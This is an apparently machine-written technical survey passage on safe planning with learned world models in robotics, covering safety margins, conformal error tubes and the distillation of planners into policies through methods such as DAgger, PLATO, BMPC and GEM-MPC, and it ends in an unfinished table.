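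Planners that put safety first can also fail to reach the goal. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) built a simple navigation problem in which a robot must stay in its lane and out of a forbidden area, but the lane to the goal crosses that area. The robot can reach the goal only by breaking one of these constraints. In all 20 runs, Wen and Topcu's method respected both constraints and never reached the goal, because standing still broke neither. The paper's own method, TierCEM, takes a ranked list of constraints, with progress towards the goal at the top. It reached the goal in every run, each time breaking the lower-ranked of the other two constraints. These tests used exact dynamics, so model error did not affect the results. If both constraints protect people, standing still is the right choice, so the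 designer has to decide whether the planner may break any constraint.

Averaging safe plans can produce an unsafe one. If one plan passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into the pillar. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore avoids the weighted average that MPPI normally returns. Its planner replaces the unsafe beginning of a sampled plan with a safe beginning from another, and switches to a recovery procedure after five failed attempts.

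A short planning horizon can also hide danger. A planner that looks eight steps ahead cannot detect a collision on the ninth, and a fast robot may by then be unable to stop. Younger's planner limits how quickly the robot may approach a hazard. If h is the predicted distance to the nearest hazard minus a safety margin, the plan must satisfy

$$h_{k+1} \ge 0.95\, h_k$$

at every step k. A robot 1 metre outside the margin may come at most 5 cm closer in the next step, and the permitted approach slows down as the distance shrinks. Researchers call such a function a *control barrier function*. Since the planner checks it with predicted distances, it holds only in the model.

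### Why search finds the model's errors

Suppose that a search comes across 200 tempting but unsafe plans, and that the model misjudges each one as safe with an independent probability of 1%. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

The model is right about 99% of these 200 unsafe plans, but the planner may well choose one that the model gets wrong, because those plans have high rewards and no predicted cost. In practice, the model makes the same errors on similar plans, so the 200 plans are not 200 independent chances of a mistake. An ensemble reduces the danger because an unsafe plan passes only if every network misses the violation. If four networks each missed 10% of unsafe plans independently, all four would miss only 0.01%, and the chance that at least one of the 200 plans passed would be about 2%. But networks trained on overlapping data make some of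 the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller.

Good average accuracy is therefore no proof of safety, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out in their survey. Qu and colleagues state the problem formally. Let J(a) be the value that the model predicts for plan a, J*(a) its true value, and e(a) = J(a) − J*(a) the error. The planner chooses the plan â with the highest predicted value, while a* is the plan that is really best. By the planner's choice, J(â) is at least J(a*). Writing each prediction as the true value plus the error and rearranging gives

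$$0 \;\le\; J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \;\le\; e(\hat a) - e(a^*)$$

The middle term is the *regret*, the value lost by choosing â instead of the best plan. Now suppose that the model is unbiased, meaning that its error for any fixed plan averages zero. Then e(a*) averages zero too, and

$$\mathbb{E}[e(\hat a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a)] \;\ge\; 0$$

So even an unbiased model overestimates the value of the chosen plan on average, by at least the expected regret. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. For example, suppose three plans are each worth 5, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is 6 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. The chosen plan's estimate therefore averages 5.75, although the plan is worth 5. With ten plans, the average would be almost 6.

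The value in Qu and colleagues' result includes a penalty for predicted collisions, so underestimating a danger counts as an error just as overestimating a reward does. They also prove that, under certain conditions, their planner finds the plan with the highest predicted value if it has unlimited samples. More search reduces the planner's error, but the regret can still be as large as the model's errors allow.

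### Two tests of the problem

Qu and colleagues tested SAFER in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained its world model on 22 million recorded steps, which include more than 30,000 collisions, most of them by partly trained drivers. An expert program labelled every step with the action it would have taken, and a policy that imitates the expert gives the planner a starting point. The test therefore covers planning with a learned model, but the policy imitates a separate expert rather than the planner. The table shows results from 228 test drives per controller, with infractions given per 100 km.

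| Controller | Red lights run | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Drives that ended blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy alone | 1.3 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 14.9% |
| Planner without risk penalty | 5.7 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0% |
| Planner with risk penalty | 4.3 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8% |
| Same, dynamics model retrained | 1.0 | 14.7 | 22.7 | 8.3% |
| Same, reward and risk predictors also retrained | 1.3 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6% |

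With planning, the car was less likely to get stuck but ran more than four times as many red lights as with the policy that only imitated the expert. A penalty on predicted collision risk cut pedestrian collisions by more than a third but had less effect on red-light violations, which the penalty did not cover. Qu and colleagues then retrained parts of the model on a million steps of the planner's driving. Retraining the dynamics model alone reduced red-light violations to 1.0. The rules for scoring plans had not changed, which suggests that prediction errors had caused much of the problem. The improvement did not carry over to two towns where the car had not driven during training, and the overall driving score there stayed the same.

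Younger tested whether considering more plans makes a planner less safe. The study used the Point robot's Goal task at two levels of difficulty, with models trained on a fixed dataset and no imitation. An episode ended at its first violation. The cross-entropy method and MPPI were each run with 512 and with 65,536 plans per round. On the easier task, the larger number of plans raised the share of episodes with a violation from 18% to 26% for the cross-entropy method and from 23% to 24% for MPPI. On the harder task, the share barely changed for either planner.

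The rise from 18% to 26% fits the theory, but it is only about ten more failures in 120 episodes, and chance could produce a difference of that size. The evidence is stronger that much more computation did not make the planners safer. It raised the reward in most cases, but the reward fell slightly for the cross-entropy method on the easier task.

Sampling planners can only filter the plans they happen to draw. Younger's alternative, *successive convexification*, uses the constraint to direct the search. It approximates the model with straight lines around a starting plan, solves this simpler problem exactly, and repeats from the improved plan. Starting from a plan found by MPPI, it violated the constraint in 21% of episodes in the main comparison, compared with 25% for each sampling planner given the same computing time. The difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when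 averaged over all six models. Without the sampled start, 58% of episodes failed.

The method has a practical advantage over sampling planners because it can report that no safe plan exists near the current one. When a sampling planner finds no safe plan, it could be because none exists or because the planner drew too few samples.

Younger also found that undetected errors caused few of the violations. For every planner, 93% to 98% of violations came within ten steps of a plan that had already failed the safety check in the model. In these cases the model had predicted the danger, but the planner had no safe alternative and continued. A fallback policy that took over at such moments might have prevented many violations, but the study did not include one.

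### Penalising uncertainty

One remedy is to treat uncertainty as if it were a cost. In the method called CAP, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the cost constraint with

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le d$$

where u measures the model's uncertainty and κ sets the degree of caution. If a plan has a predicted cost of 10 and a total uncertainty of 4, and the limit is 20, the plan counts as 18 with κ = 2 and passes. With κ = 3 it counts as 22 and fails.

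For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty u keeps every policy during training within the limit, with high probability. The required penalty is very large. With 64 states, four actions and 95% confidence in a single policy, it is about 8.9 divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The agent needs 79 tries to bring the penalty down to 1, the full cost of an unsafe step in Safety Gym, and about 7,900 to bring it down to 0.1. The theorem then multiplies the penalty by another factor to allow for future costs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so strict that no policy satisfies the constraint.

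In practice they use a smaller penalty and adjust κ after each episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

J_c is the cost that the agent actually incurred, and α sets how quickly κ changes. The rule has the same form as a Lagrange multiplier update, but κ determines how much the planner relies on the model, whereas the multiplier sets the penalty for a violation.

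In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP had no violations during training, while versions with a fixed κ had more violations and earned less reward. Ma and colleagues then combined CAP with an ensemble and the constrained cross-entropy method, again without imitation. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, CAP earned slightly more reward after 100,000 steps than the model-free PPO-Lagrangian did after a million. CAP broke the limit in 1.7 episodes on average, compared with 108 for PPO-Lagrangian. In a racing game played from images, where the car was never supposed to skid, 93 of CAP's 200 training episodes still included a violation. Low fixed values of κ led to violations, and the highest often prevented the agent from learning the task.

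CAP gives up the guarantee to get a usable policy. It becomes more cautious only after the agent has incurred too much cost, which is too late if a single violation is unacceptable. When the limit is zero, as in the racing game, the observed cost can never fall below it, so κ can rise but never fall. The penalty also depends on uncertainty that the ensemble can detect. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, u is small and even a large κ adds little protection.

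Latyshev and colleagues make a similar correction. They object that the constrained cross-entropy method treats predicted costs as exact, and their planner adjusts its cost threshold according to its current estimates of the costs of the policy's own plans.

### Keeping a safety margin

A simpler remedy is to make the planner keep a margin around every hazard, so that a small prediction error does no harm. Younger tried margins from zero to half a metre. On the easier task, the planner based on successive convexification had violations in 57% of episodes with no margin and in 7% with a half-metre margin. The average reward peaked at 1.9 with a 10 cm margin and fell to 0.6 at half a metre, because the robot had less room to move.

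On the harder task, which has more hazards and also fragile vases, violations fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with a margin of 10 or 20 cm. They then rose to 43% at half a metre, and the average reward became negative. With this largest margin, the planner found no acceptable plan nearby on 26% of steps, compared with none when there was no margin. When a margin rules out every plan, the planner has to break its own constraint, and the resulting action may be worse than a plan with a smaller margin.

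A fixed margin is also the same everywhere, so it wastes space where the model is accurate and may be too small where the model is inaccurate.

### Planning with calibrated error bounds

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) derive the margin from measured errors. They train a world model on camera images from a fixed dataset and set part of the data aside to test it. A second network estimates the size of the model's error in each situation, and they divide each measured error by that estimate. They then apply *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones.

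If a ten-step plan may have at most a 10% chance of exceeding the bounds, each step is allowed a 1% chance. Given 999 held-out errors, the method takes the 990th smallest as the bound. With fewer than 99 held-out examples, there is no finite bound at the 1% level.

The planner then computes a *tube*, the region around the planned path where the system could end up if every error stayed within its bound. The tube tends to widen further ahead because early errors affect later steps, though the planner also computes corrections that keep the system close to the path. The whole tube has to stay clear of the predicted hazards and inside the region that the data cover. The planned path therefore keeps a wider margin from hazards where predictions are less accurate.

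Nath and colleagues tested this planner without imitation on three simulated tasks, with 35 random starting points and goals for each. When a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above a height limit, 94% of trials were safe, compared with 31% for a similar planner without tubes. When two robot arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, 100% of trials were safe, compared with 69% for the planner without tubes. On a simple two-joint arm, both planners were always safe. Even 35 safe trials out of 35 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The team also moved a rope with real robot arms, but that version of the planner had no safety constraints.

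The planner reached the goal in 89% of the rope trials with tubes and 92% without them, so the tubes reduced success only slightly there. A larger limitation is that the proof assumes errors during planning are statistically interchangeable with the held-out errors. An optimising planner tends to favour unusual states where the predictions are too favourable, and the held-out errors may not represent those states. Nath and colleagues try to prevent this by varying the starting points and goals in the calibration data and by confining the tubes to familiar states. These measures make the assumption more plausible, but they also prevent the agent from exploring beyond its existing data.

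Careful planning also takes time, and a robot that acts 50 times a second has only 0.02 seconds for each action. Nath and colleagues' planner needed 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step. Successive convexification took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds with a horizon of ten steps, and more than 2 seconds with longer ones. Even Younger's quickest sampling planners took 0.03 seconds.

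## How does a policy learn to imitate planned actions?

Planning at every step is often too slow for a robot, and the planner solves every problem from scratch. A drone that has searched for a way around a tree repeats the search when it meets the tree again. A policy that imitates the planner can reuse the results of earlier searches.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, treats this as a general technique. For each state x, the planner solves

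$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y f(y; x)$$

where y is the action and f measures how bad it is. A network learns to predict y* from x, which spreads, or *amortizes*, the cost of the search over many decisions. Training by *regression* moves the network's output towards the planner's answer. *Objective-based* training needs no planner's answer and adjusts the network until its own outputs have a low f. Imitation is regression, while model-free methods that train a policy against a critic are objective-based. Amos notes that such networks work best when the solution is predictable from x. That is harder where a small change in position switches the best route from one side of a tree to the other.

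Imitation also lets the policy use inputs that differ from the planner's. A planner needs the full state, such as the exact positions of a drone and the trees around it, but outdoors the drone may have only a camera. *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) suggests measuring the full state during training with extra equipment, such as a motion capture system. The planner chooses an action from those measurements, and the policy learns to produce the same action from the camera image. Nobody has to model how the images arise, and the trained policy works without the extra equipment.

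### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary regression on data recorded while the planner controls the robot. The policy network μ_θ learns to predict the planned action u* from the observation o:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(o,\,u^*)} \|u^* - \mu_\theta(o)\|^2$$

The weakness of this method is that the training data contain only states the planner visited. Suppose the planner always flies a drone down the middle of a canyon, and the learner steers slightly too far to the right. The drone drifts closer to the wall than the planner ever flew, so the data have no example of how to recover. The next error is likely to be larger and takes the drone even further from familiar states, a problem researchers call *compounding error*.

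A simple bound shows how bad it can get. Let an episode last T steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let ε be the probability that the learner deviates from the teacher in a state that the teacher visits. There are T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil at most T steps, so

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can be as high as 100. That is the largest cost an episode can have, so a learner that agrees with its teacher 99% of the time has no useful guarantee. The bound is somewhat pessimistic. If the first mistake ruined every step from then on, the expected cost would be about 37, which is still very high for an error rate of 1%.

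### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2011 called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects training examples in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the teacher's data.
2. Run a mixture of the two, in which the teacher acts with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β.
3. In every state visited, compute what the teacher would have done, and add that action to the data as the correct answer.
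4. Retrain the learner on all the data, reduce β and repeat.

A planner suits this role because it can label any state with an action, including states it would never enter itself. In the canyon, the data now include views from close to the wall, each paired with the action that steers the drone back to the middle.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the extra cost then grows only linearly with the length of the episode, as δTε plus a constant. Here δ is the extra cost of a single mistake if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can repair mistakes quickly, so that δ = 1, the main term is 100 × 0.01 = 1 instead of 100. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, δ can be as large as 100 and the main term is 100 again, so DAgger's guarantee is weakest where a single error is fatal. The result also assumes that the learner can imitate the teacher closely, which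 may be false if the planner has information that the camera doesn't show.

DAgger can also be unsafe during training, because a partly trained policy controls more of the flight as β falls, and its mistakes can crash a real drone.

*Guided policy search*, a family of methods from the same period, adapts the teacher to the learner instead. An optimiser finds a good trajectory for one situation, and a penalty keeps it close to what the learner would do. The version that uses a model predictive controller as the teacher requires the environment to return to exactly the same starting states for each attempt. Kahn and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to move through a crowd, where everyone would have to walk the same paths again each time.

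### PLATO

Like DAgger, PLATO (Policy Learning using Adaptive Trajectory Optimization) aims to train the learner in the states that the learner itself would reach. But a planner chooses every action during training, and the learner controls the drone only afterwards.

At each step the planner solves two problems. To decide how to fly, it minimises

$$J_t(\pi \mid x_t) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(u \mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(u \mid o_t)\big)$$

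where J_t is the expected cost of the rest of the flight from the state x_t, and the KL term measures how far the planner's choice of action u departs from what the learner would do given the observation o_t. The weight λ sets the importance of staying close to the learner. To produce the training label, the planner solves the same problem again without the KL term. The drone executes the compromise, but the data record the best action.

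For example, suppose the best action is to fly straight ahead, and the learner would steer 10 degrees to the right. In open space a small detour does little harm, so the planner might compromise on 5 degrees. If there is a wall on the right, the same detour is much more dangerous, and the planner might steer only 1 degree to the right. The label is "straight ahead" in both cases. The drone thus visits states that the learner's errors would lead to, but the planner imitates those errors less when they are dangerous.

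The KL term applies only to the current step. To include later steps, the planner would have to predict what the camera will show and how the learner will react, and PLATO has no model of the camera. With λ = 0, the method is plain behaviour cloning. As λ grows, it approaches the version of DAgger in which the learner flies alone after the first round. Kahn and colleagues chose λ by starting at zero and raising it until the planner's flights began to worsen.

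### What the theorem guarantees

Kahn and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of the learned policy. In a slightly simplified form, it is

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + \delta T\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\theta^*}} + \delta T(T+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\theta^*}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\lambda\theta}}$$

where ε_θ* limits the KL divergence between the learner and the labels, and ε_λθ limits the divergence between the planner's flown actions and the learner's. Take T = 100, δ = 1 and a value of 0.0001 for both divergences, so that each square root is 0.01. The middle term is then 1 and the last is about 1, which gives an extra cost of roughly 2. If λ is large enough to keep ε_λθ below a constant divided by T², the bound grows linearly with T, as DAgger's does.

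As with DAgger, the proof assumes that the teacher can repair mistakes quickly. It also assumes that the learner matches the labels closely on the training states. It applies the same error limit to other states the learner may reach, even though there are no labels there to enforce it. If the learner could be wrong every time in those states, the last term would be about 101 instead of 1.

The theorem's assumption also conflicts with safe training. It requires the planner to act almost exactly like the learner in every state, even when the learner is still poor. But PLATO is safe during training because the planner can choose a different action when the learner's would cause a crash. The theorem limits the cost of the final policy but not the number of crashes during training, so the evidence on crashes has to come from experiments.

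### PLATO's quadrotor experiments

The experiments used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. One environment was a winding canyon that could turn by up to 45 degrees every half metre, with a target speed of 6 metres per second. The other was a forest of cylindrical trees about 2.5 metres apart, with a target speed of 2 metres per second. The learner received the drone's orientation and velocities, plus either 30 laser distance readings or a black-and-white image of 5 by 20 pixels. Its network had only two hidden layers of 40 units.

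Kahn and colleagues compared PLATO with behaviour cloning, with DAgger under four schedules for reducing β, and with *coaching*, a variant of DAgger that uses easier labels that are closer to the learner's own actions. They trained ten policies per method. After every two minutes of training flight, they tested each policy on 20 flights and measured how long it flew before crashing. PLATO learned faster than the other methods, and its final policies were better or about as good. Some versions of DAgger eventually flew as well as PLATO, but they crashed far more often in training.

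During training, PLATO averaged fewer than one crash per two-minute round, about the same as the planner flying without any KL term. Moving towards the learner's behaviour therefore barely reduced the planner's safety. DAgger and coaching began to crash frequently once the learner had more control. A careful schedule reduced these crashes but could not prevent them when the environment changed. In one experiment, the drone moved from the canyon to the forest halfway through training. A policy trained only in the canyon could not fly among trees, so the methods that let it control the drone crashed many times. PLATO still averaged fewer than one crash per round, because the learner's actions scored poorly under the planner's objective in the forest and the planner departed from them without anyone having to detect the change.

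This result is useful for learning in deployment, where surroundings change without warning. Kahn and colleagues give the example of a drone that explores a building and reaches a floor where the walls are a different colour. The learner might fail immediately, but a planner with access to the walls' locations would not.

However, the planner was given the locations of the walls. PLATO assumed that the drone's dynamics were known in advance and that the true state was available throughout training. Kahn and colleagues say that the dynamics could also be learned, but they did not test this, and a planner with a learned model might have steered into the trees as the learner did. The planner also had no hard safety constraint, only a penalty for coming too close to an obstacle. The experiments therefore tested imitation and planning, but not a learned model or a cost limit.

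PLATO also did better than guided policy search in a version of the forest task with fixed starting states. In another test, a policy given the raw observations flew much better than one given the drone's exact state and a local map of obstacles. More information doesn't always make imitation easier, because the right action may be a more complicated function of the map than of the distance readings.

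### Imitating plans from a learned model

In *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017) trained a policy to imitate a planner that used a learned model. They first trained a network on 10,000 episodes of random actions to predict the next state and reward. The planner started from random action sequences and improved them by gradient descent through this network. They then ran the planner from states in the recorded episodes and trained the policy on both the planned actions and the predicted states. This needed no further environment steps.

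In the first task, the agent had to reach a goal on a grid without hitting obstacles. The table compares the planner, the policy that imitated it, and TRPO, a model-free method.

| Grid | Method | Accuracy | Time per action | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | Planner | 94.0% | 0.03 s | 54,000 |
| 8 × 8 | Imitating policy | 91.4% | under 0.001 s | 54,000 |
| 8 × 8 | TRPO | 82.4% | under 0.001 s | 22 million |
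| 16 × 16 | Planner | 66.4% | 0.51 s | 110,000 |
| 16 × 16 | Imitating policy | 52.6% | under 0.001 s | 110,000 |
| 16 × 16 | TRPO | 33.1% | under 0.001 s | 3 million |

Imitation reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points on the small grid and by almost 14 on the large one. On the small grid, it also made each decision at least 30 times faster. In a second task, the agent had to pilot a spaceship past a planet to coloured waypoints and send the matching signal. The imitating policy averaged a reward of 12.2 on this task, slightly above the planner's 11.1, and took 0.01 seconds per action instead of 0.19. A2C, another model-free method, averaged −19.2 after almost five times as many environment steps.

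The planner's performance depended on the accuracy of its model. Henaff and colleagues added noise to the actions when they trained the model. Without that noise, the planner's accuracy on the small grid fell from 94% to 26%, because the search found action sequences for which the model wrongly predicted high rewards. A policy that imitates such plans also learns the model's mistakes. The method needed fewer environment steps but did not make them safe, since it gathered its data with random actions and treated a collision as a loss of reward.

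In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn, Fearing and Levine (2018) planned with a learned model, used DAgger to train a policy to imitate the plans, and then improved the policy with TRPO. On simulated walking and swimming robots, this needed three to five times fewer environment steps than model-free learning alone. Imitating the plans gave the policy a quick start, and TRPO could then improve it beyond what planning with an imperfect model had achieved. But in the TRPO stage the policy learned by trial and error, without the planner to correct it.

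### Does imitating a plan improve the policy?

In Nagabandi and colleagues' method, the policy is not used in planning. Wang and Ba's POPLIN (2019) connected the two more closely. According to *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2023), POPLIN uses the cross-entropy method to search over the parameters of a policy network instead of over actions, then trains the policy on the results by behaviour cloning.

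Li and colleagues asked whether a policy trained on plans is certain to be better than the one before it. Their method, MPDP (Model-based Planning Distilled to Policy), plans H steps ahead by maximising

$$J^H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i\big(r_{t+i} - \log \pi(a_{t+i} \mid s_{t+i})\big) + \gamma^H V^{\text{old}}(s_{t+H})\Big]$$

where the logarithm rewards varied actions, to encourage exploration, and V^old estimates what the old policy would earn after the plan ends. The new policy adopts only the first step of each plan and discards the rest.

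The new policy is then provably at least as good as the old one in every state. Following the old policy is one of the possible plans, so the best plan from any state can't be worse. After the first step, a new plan made from the next state extends one step further than the remainder of the old plan, so it is at least as good as continuing the old one. Repeating this argument at every step gives the result.

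The proof assumes that the model is exact and that the planner finds the best plan. Even then, a longer horizon H doesn't always give a better policy, although the policy approaches the optimum as H grows. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. If each step earns at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, and a policy trained on 12-step plans may fall short of the best possible value by up to 89.

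Looking further ahead with a learned model also adds prediction errors. MPDP therefore ends a plan early when the networks in its ensemble disagree too much, and subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average planning horizon grew from 2 steps to 12 as the model improved. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MPDP performed as well after 140,000 environment steps as POPLIN did after 200,000. A stronger penalty kept the agent in states that the model predicted well, but too strong a penalty restricted exploration, which reduced the final reward.

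In practice, MPDP passes gradients from the planning objective directly to the policy, so it is closer to Amos's objective-based training than to cloning. MPDP's learned policy also acts in the environment during training, whereas in PLATO the planner chooses every action.

### When the policy and the planner drift apart

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC, the basis of several current methods. It learns a world model and plans only a few steps ahead. A learned critic Q estimates all the reward after that, so the value of a plan of H steps is

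$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

where R is the predicted reward and z the model's compressed state. A policy network suggests some of the plans and supplies the action a_H for the critic. The planner refines the suggestions with MPPI and chooses the actions that the agent executes. In the successor TD-MPC2, the policy doesn't imitate the planner. It trains to maximise Q, as a model-free policy would.

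Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that this causes a serious error. The critic learns the value of following the policy, but the planner collects the data. If the critic overestimates an action that the policy favours, a model-free agent would take the action, receive less reward than expected and correct the estimate. TD-MPC2's planner may never take it, so the error can persist and spread to the estimates for other states.

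They measured the gap by comparing the critic's estimates with the rewards that the policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high on an easy task with a one-legged robot, 231% too high for a trotting robot dog, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 controls. The planner partly makes up for this by computing the first few rewards with the model, but it relies on the critic for all later rewards.

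### Cloning the planner: BMPC

Imitation can close this gap. If the policy acts like the planner, the critic learns the value of actions that the data contain. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, introduced BMPC, which replaces the policy training of TD-MPC2 with cloning. Leaving out some scaling factors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{plan}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) - \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

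The planner's output π_plan is a normal distribution over actions, and the policy learns to match both its mean and its spread. The entropy term H keeps the policy from becoming too narrow. The improved policy then leads to better plans, which become the targets for the next round of imitation.

On seven difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, BMPC needed 90,000 environment steps on average to reach 90% of its final reward, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000 to reach the same reward. BMPC's policy network alone did almost as well as its full planner, so an engineer could leave out planning after training. TD-MPC2's policy did much worse than its planner on the same kinds of task.

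Wang and colleagues also tested where the benefit comes from. Performance improved when the critic estimated the value of the imitating policy, but not when they used that policy only to suggest plans. So, at least in this family of methods, imitation not only saves time after training but also improves the planner during training, because the planner depends on the critic.

### Partial imitation: TD-M(PC)² and PL-MPC

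Lin and colleagues did not want to give up the objective-based training entirely. Their method, TD-M(PC)², still maximises the critic's value but penalises actions that the planner would have been unlikely to choose:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here μ is the planner's distribution when the step was taken, which the replay buffer stores with that step, and α sets the reward for varied actions. If the planner's standard deviation for a motor command is 0.1, a policy action 0.1 away from the planner's mean reduces log μ by 0.5, and one 0.3 away reduces it by 4.5. A large departure from the plan therefore needs a much larger gain in the critic's value estimate than a small one does.

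The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for the humanoid with 61 controls, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average reward after two million steps. It also brought the value estimates much closer to the rewards the policy earned. When Lin and colleagues replaced the loss with pure cloning on two difficult tasks, the results were nearly the same, which suggests that most of the gain came from staying close to the planner and little from the critic's extra guidance.

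Neither loss takes account of how well an episode turned out. A plan from an episode in which the humanoid fell over counts as much as one from its best run. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, added a weight for this in PL-MPC (Planning-Learning MPC), which builds on TD-M(PC)². The policy also learns to reproduce the executed actions, with the weight

$$w = \min\!\Big(10,\; \exp\frac{G - G_{\text{med}}}{G_{\text{std}}}\Big)$$

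where G is the total reward of the episode, and G_med and G_std are the median and standard deviation of recent totals. An action from an episode one standard deviation above the median has a weight of 2.7, and one from an episode equally far below it has a weight of 0.37.

PL-MPC makes two other changes. The critic learns from rewards over several steps instead of one, and the planner subtracts a penalty when its critics' estimates of the value of a plan's final state differ. The table shows average rewards on five of the thirteen HumanoidBench tasks that Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested. The target is the benchmark's reference score.

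| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 891 | 651 | 922 | 911 | 700 |
| Run | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 | 700 |
| Sit (hard) | 744 | 576 | 821 | 635 | 750 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 | 700 |
| Balance (hard) | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 | 800 |

PL-MPC did much better on the hurdle and balancing tasks but worse on running and sitting. It beat TD-M(PC)² on eight of the thirteen tasks and lost on the other five. The results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 200 on the hurdles and 255 on balancing. TD-MPC2's scores come from runs of two million steps, while the other methods trained for three million, so the comparison with TD-MPC2 is not quite even.

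The timing of imitation also mattered, and the best starting time differed between tasks. PL-MPC normally starts the weighted imitation after 200,000 steps. Waiting until 750,000 steps raised the score for sitting from 635 to 805, presumably because the planner's early actions were not yet worth copying, but it lowered the score for the hurdles from 466 to 414.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues also trained both methods only in simulation and then tested them on a real robot arm that had to place a wrench over a nut. PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 19 of 31. The difference could be due to chance, and they compared only one trained policy per method. The test shows that controllers of this kind, trained in simulation, can work on a real robot.

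### Stale plans and GEM-MPC

All three methods store plans in a replay buffer and train the policy on them later. Recorded transitions stay valid, but a recorded plan can become *stale*, because it was chosen using the model and critic at that time. If the critic later learns that a manoeuvre leads to a fall, the buffer may still contain thousands of plans that include it.

Planning again from the stored state for every training example would take far too much computation, so BMPC refreshes only a few plans at a time. Every tenth update, it plans again for 20 stored steps and puts the new plans in the buffer. Each update uses 256 examples, so this is about 0.8% of the planning needed to refresh every example. It adds 10% to 20% to the training time.

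Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026), in *GEM-MPC*, argue that newer plans are not always better. An early plan may have left several options open, while a new one may commit to a wrong action because the critic has become overconfident. Their method keeps the old plans but filters them before imitation. A stored action a_P counts as a target only if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{Q(z,\,a_i)/\lambda} \;\le\; e^{Q(z,\,a_P)/\lambda}$$

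where the a_i are actions sampled from the current policy, Q is the current critic and λ sets how much the best samples count. Suppose λ = 1 and three sampled actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. The left side is about 10.1, so the stored action passes if its value is at least 2.3. That is above the ordinary average of 2, because the exponential gives more weight to good actions. The policy thus learns only from plans that still look better than what it would do anyway.

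GEM-MPC trains two policies on the filtered plans, one for each direction of the KL divergence. Minimising KL(π_plan ‖ π) produces a broad policy, because it penalises giving low probability to any action the planner might take. Minimising KL(π ‖ π_plan) penalises actions the planner would be unlikely to take, so the resulting policy is narrow. Suppose the buffer has two plans for similar states, one with a mean action of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the other with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The broad policy would have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. The narrow one would have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3, close to the plan with the smaller standard deviation.

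The narrow policy generates plans directly. A third policy explores and maximises the critic's value, and the broad policy keeps it from moving too far from the planner. Half of the search starts from the narrow policy and half from the exploring policy, and the agent executes the first action of whichever plan scores higher.

Serra-Gomez and Moerland tested the method on 14 HumanoidBench tasks, with five runs of a million steps per task. They compared it with PO-MPC, their earlier method, which uses one policy to suggest plans and can refresh old plans as BMPC does.

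| Method | Average score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
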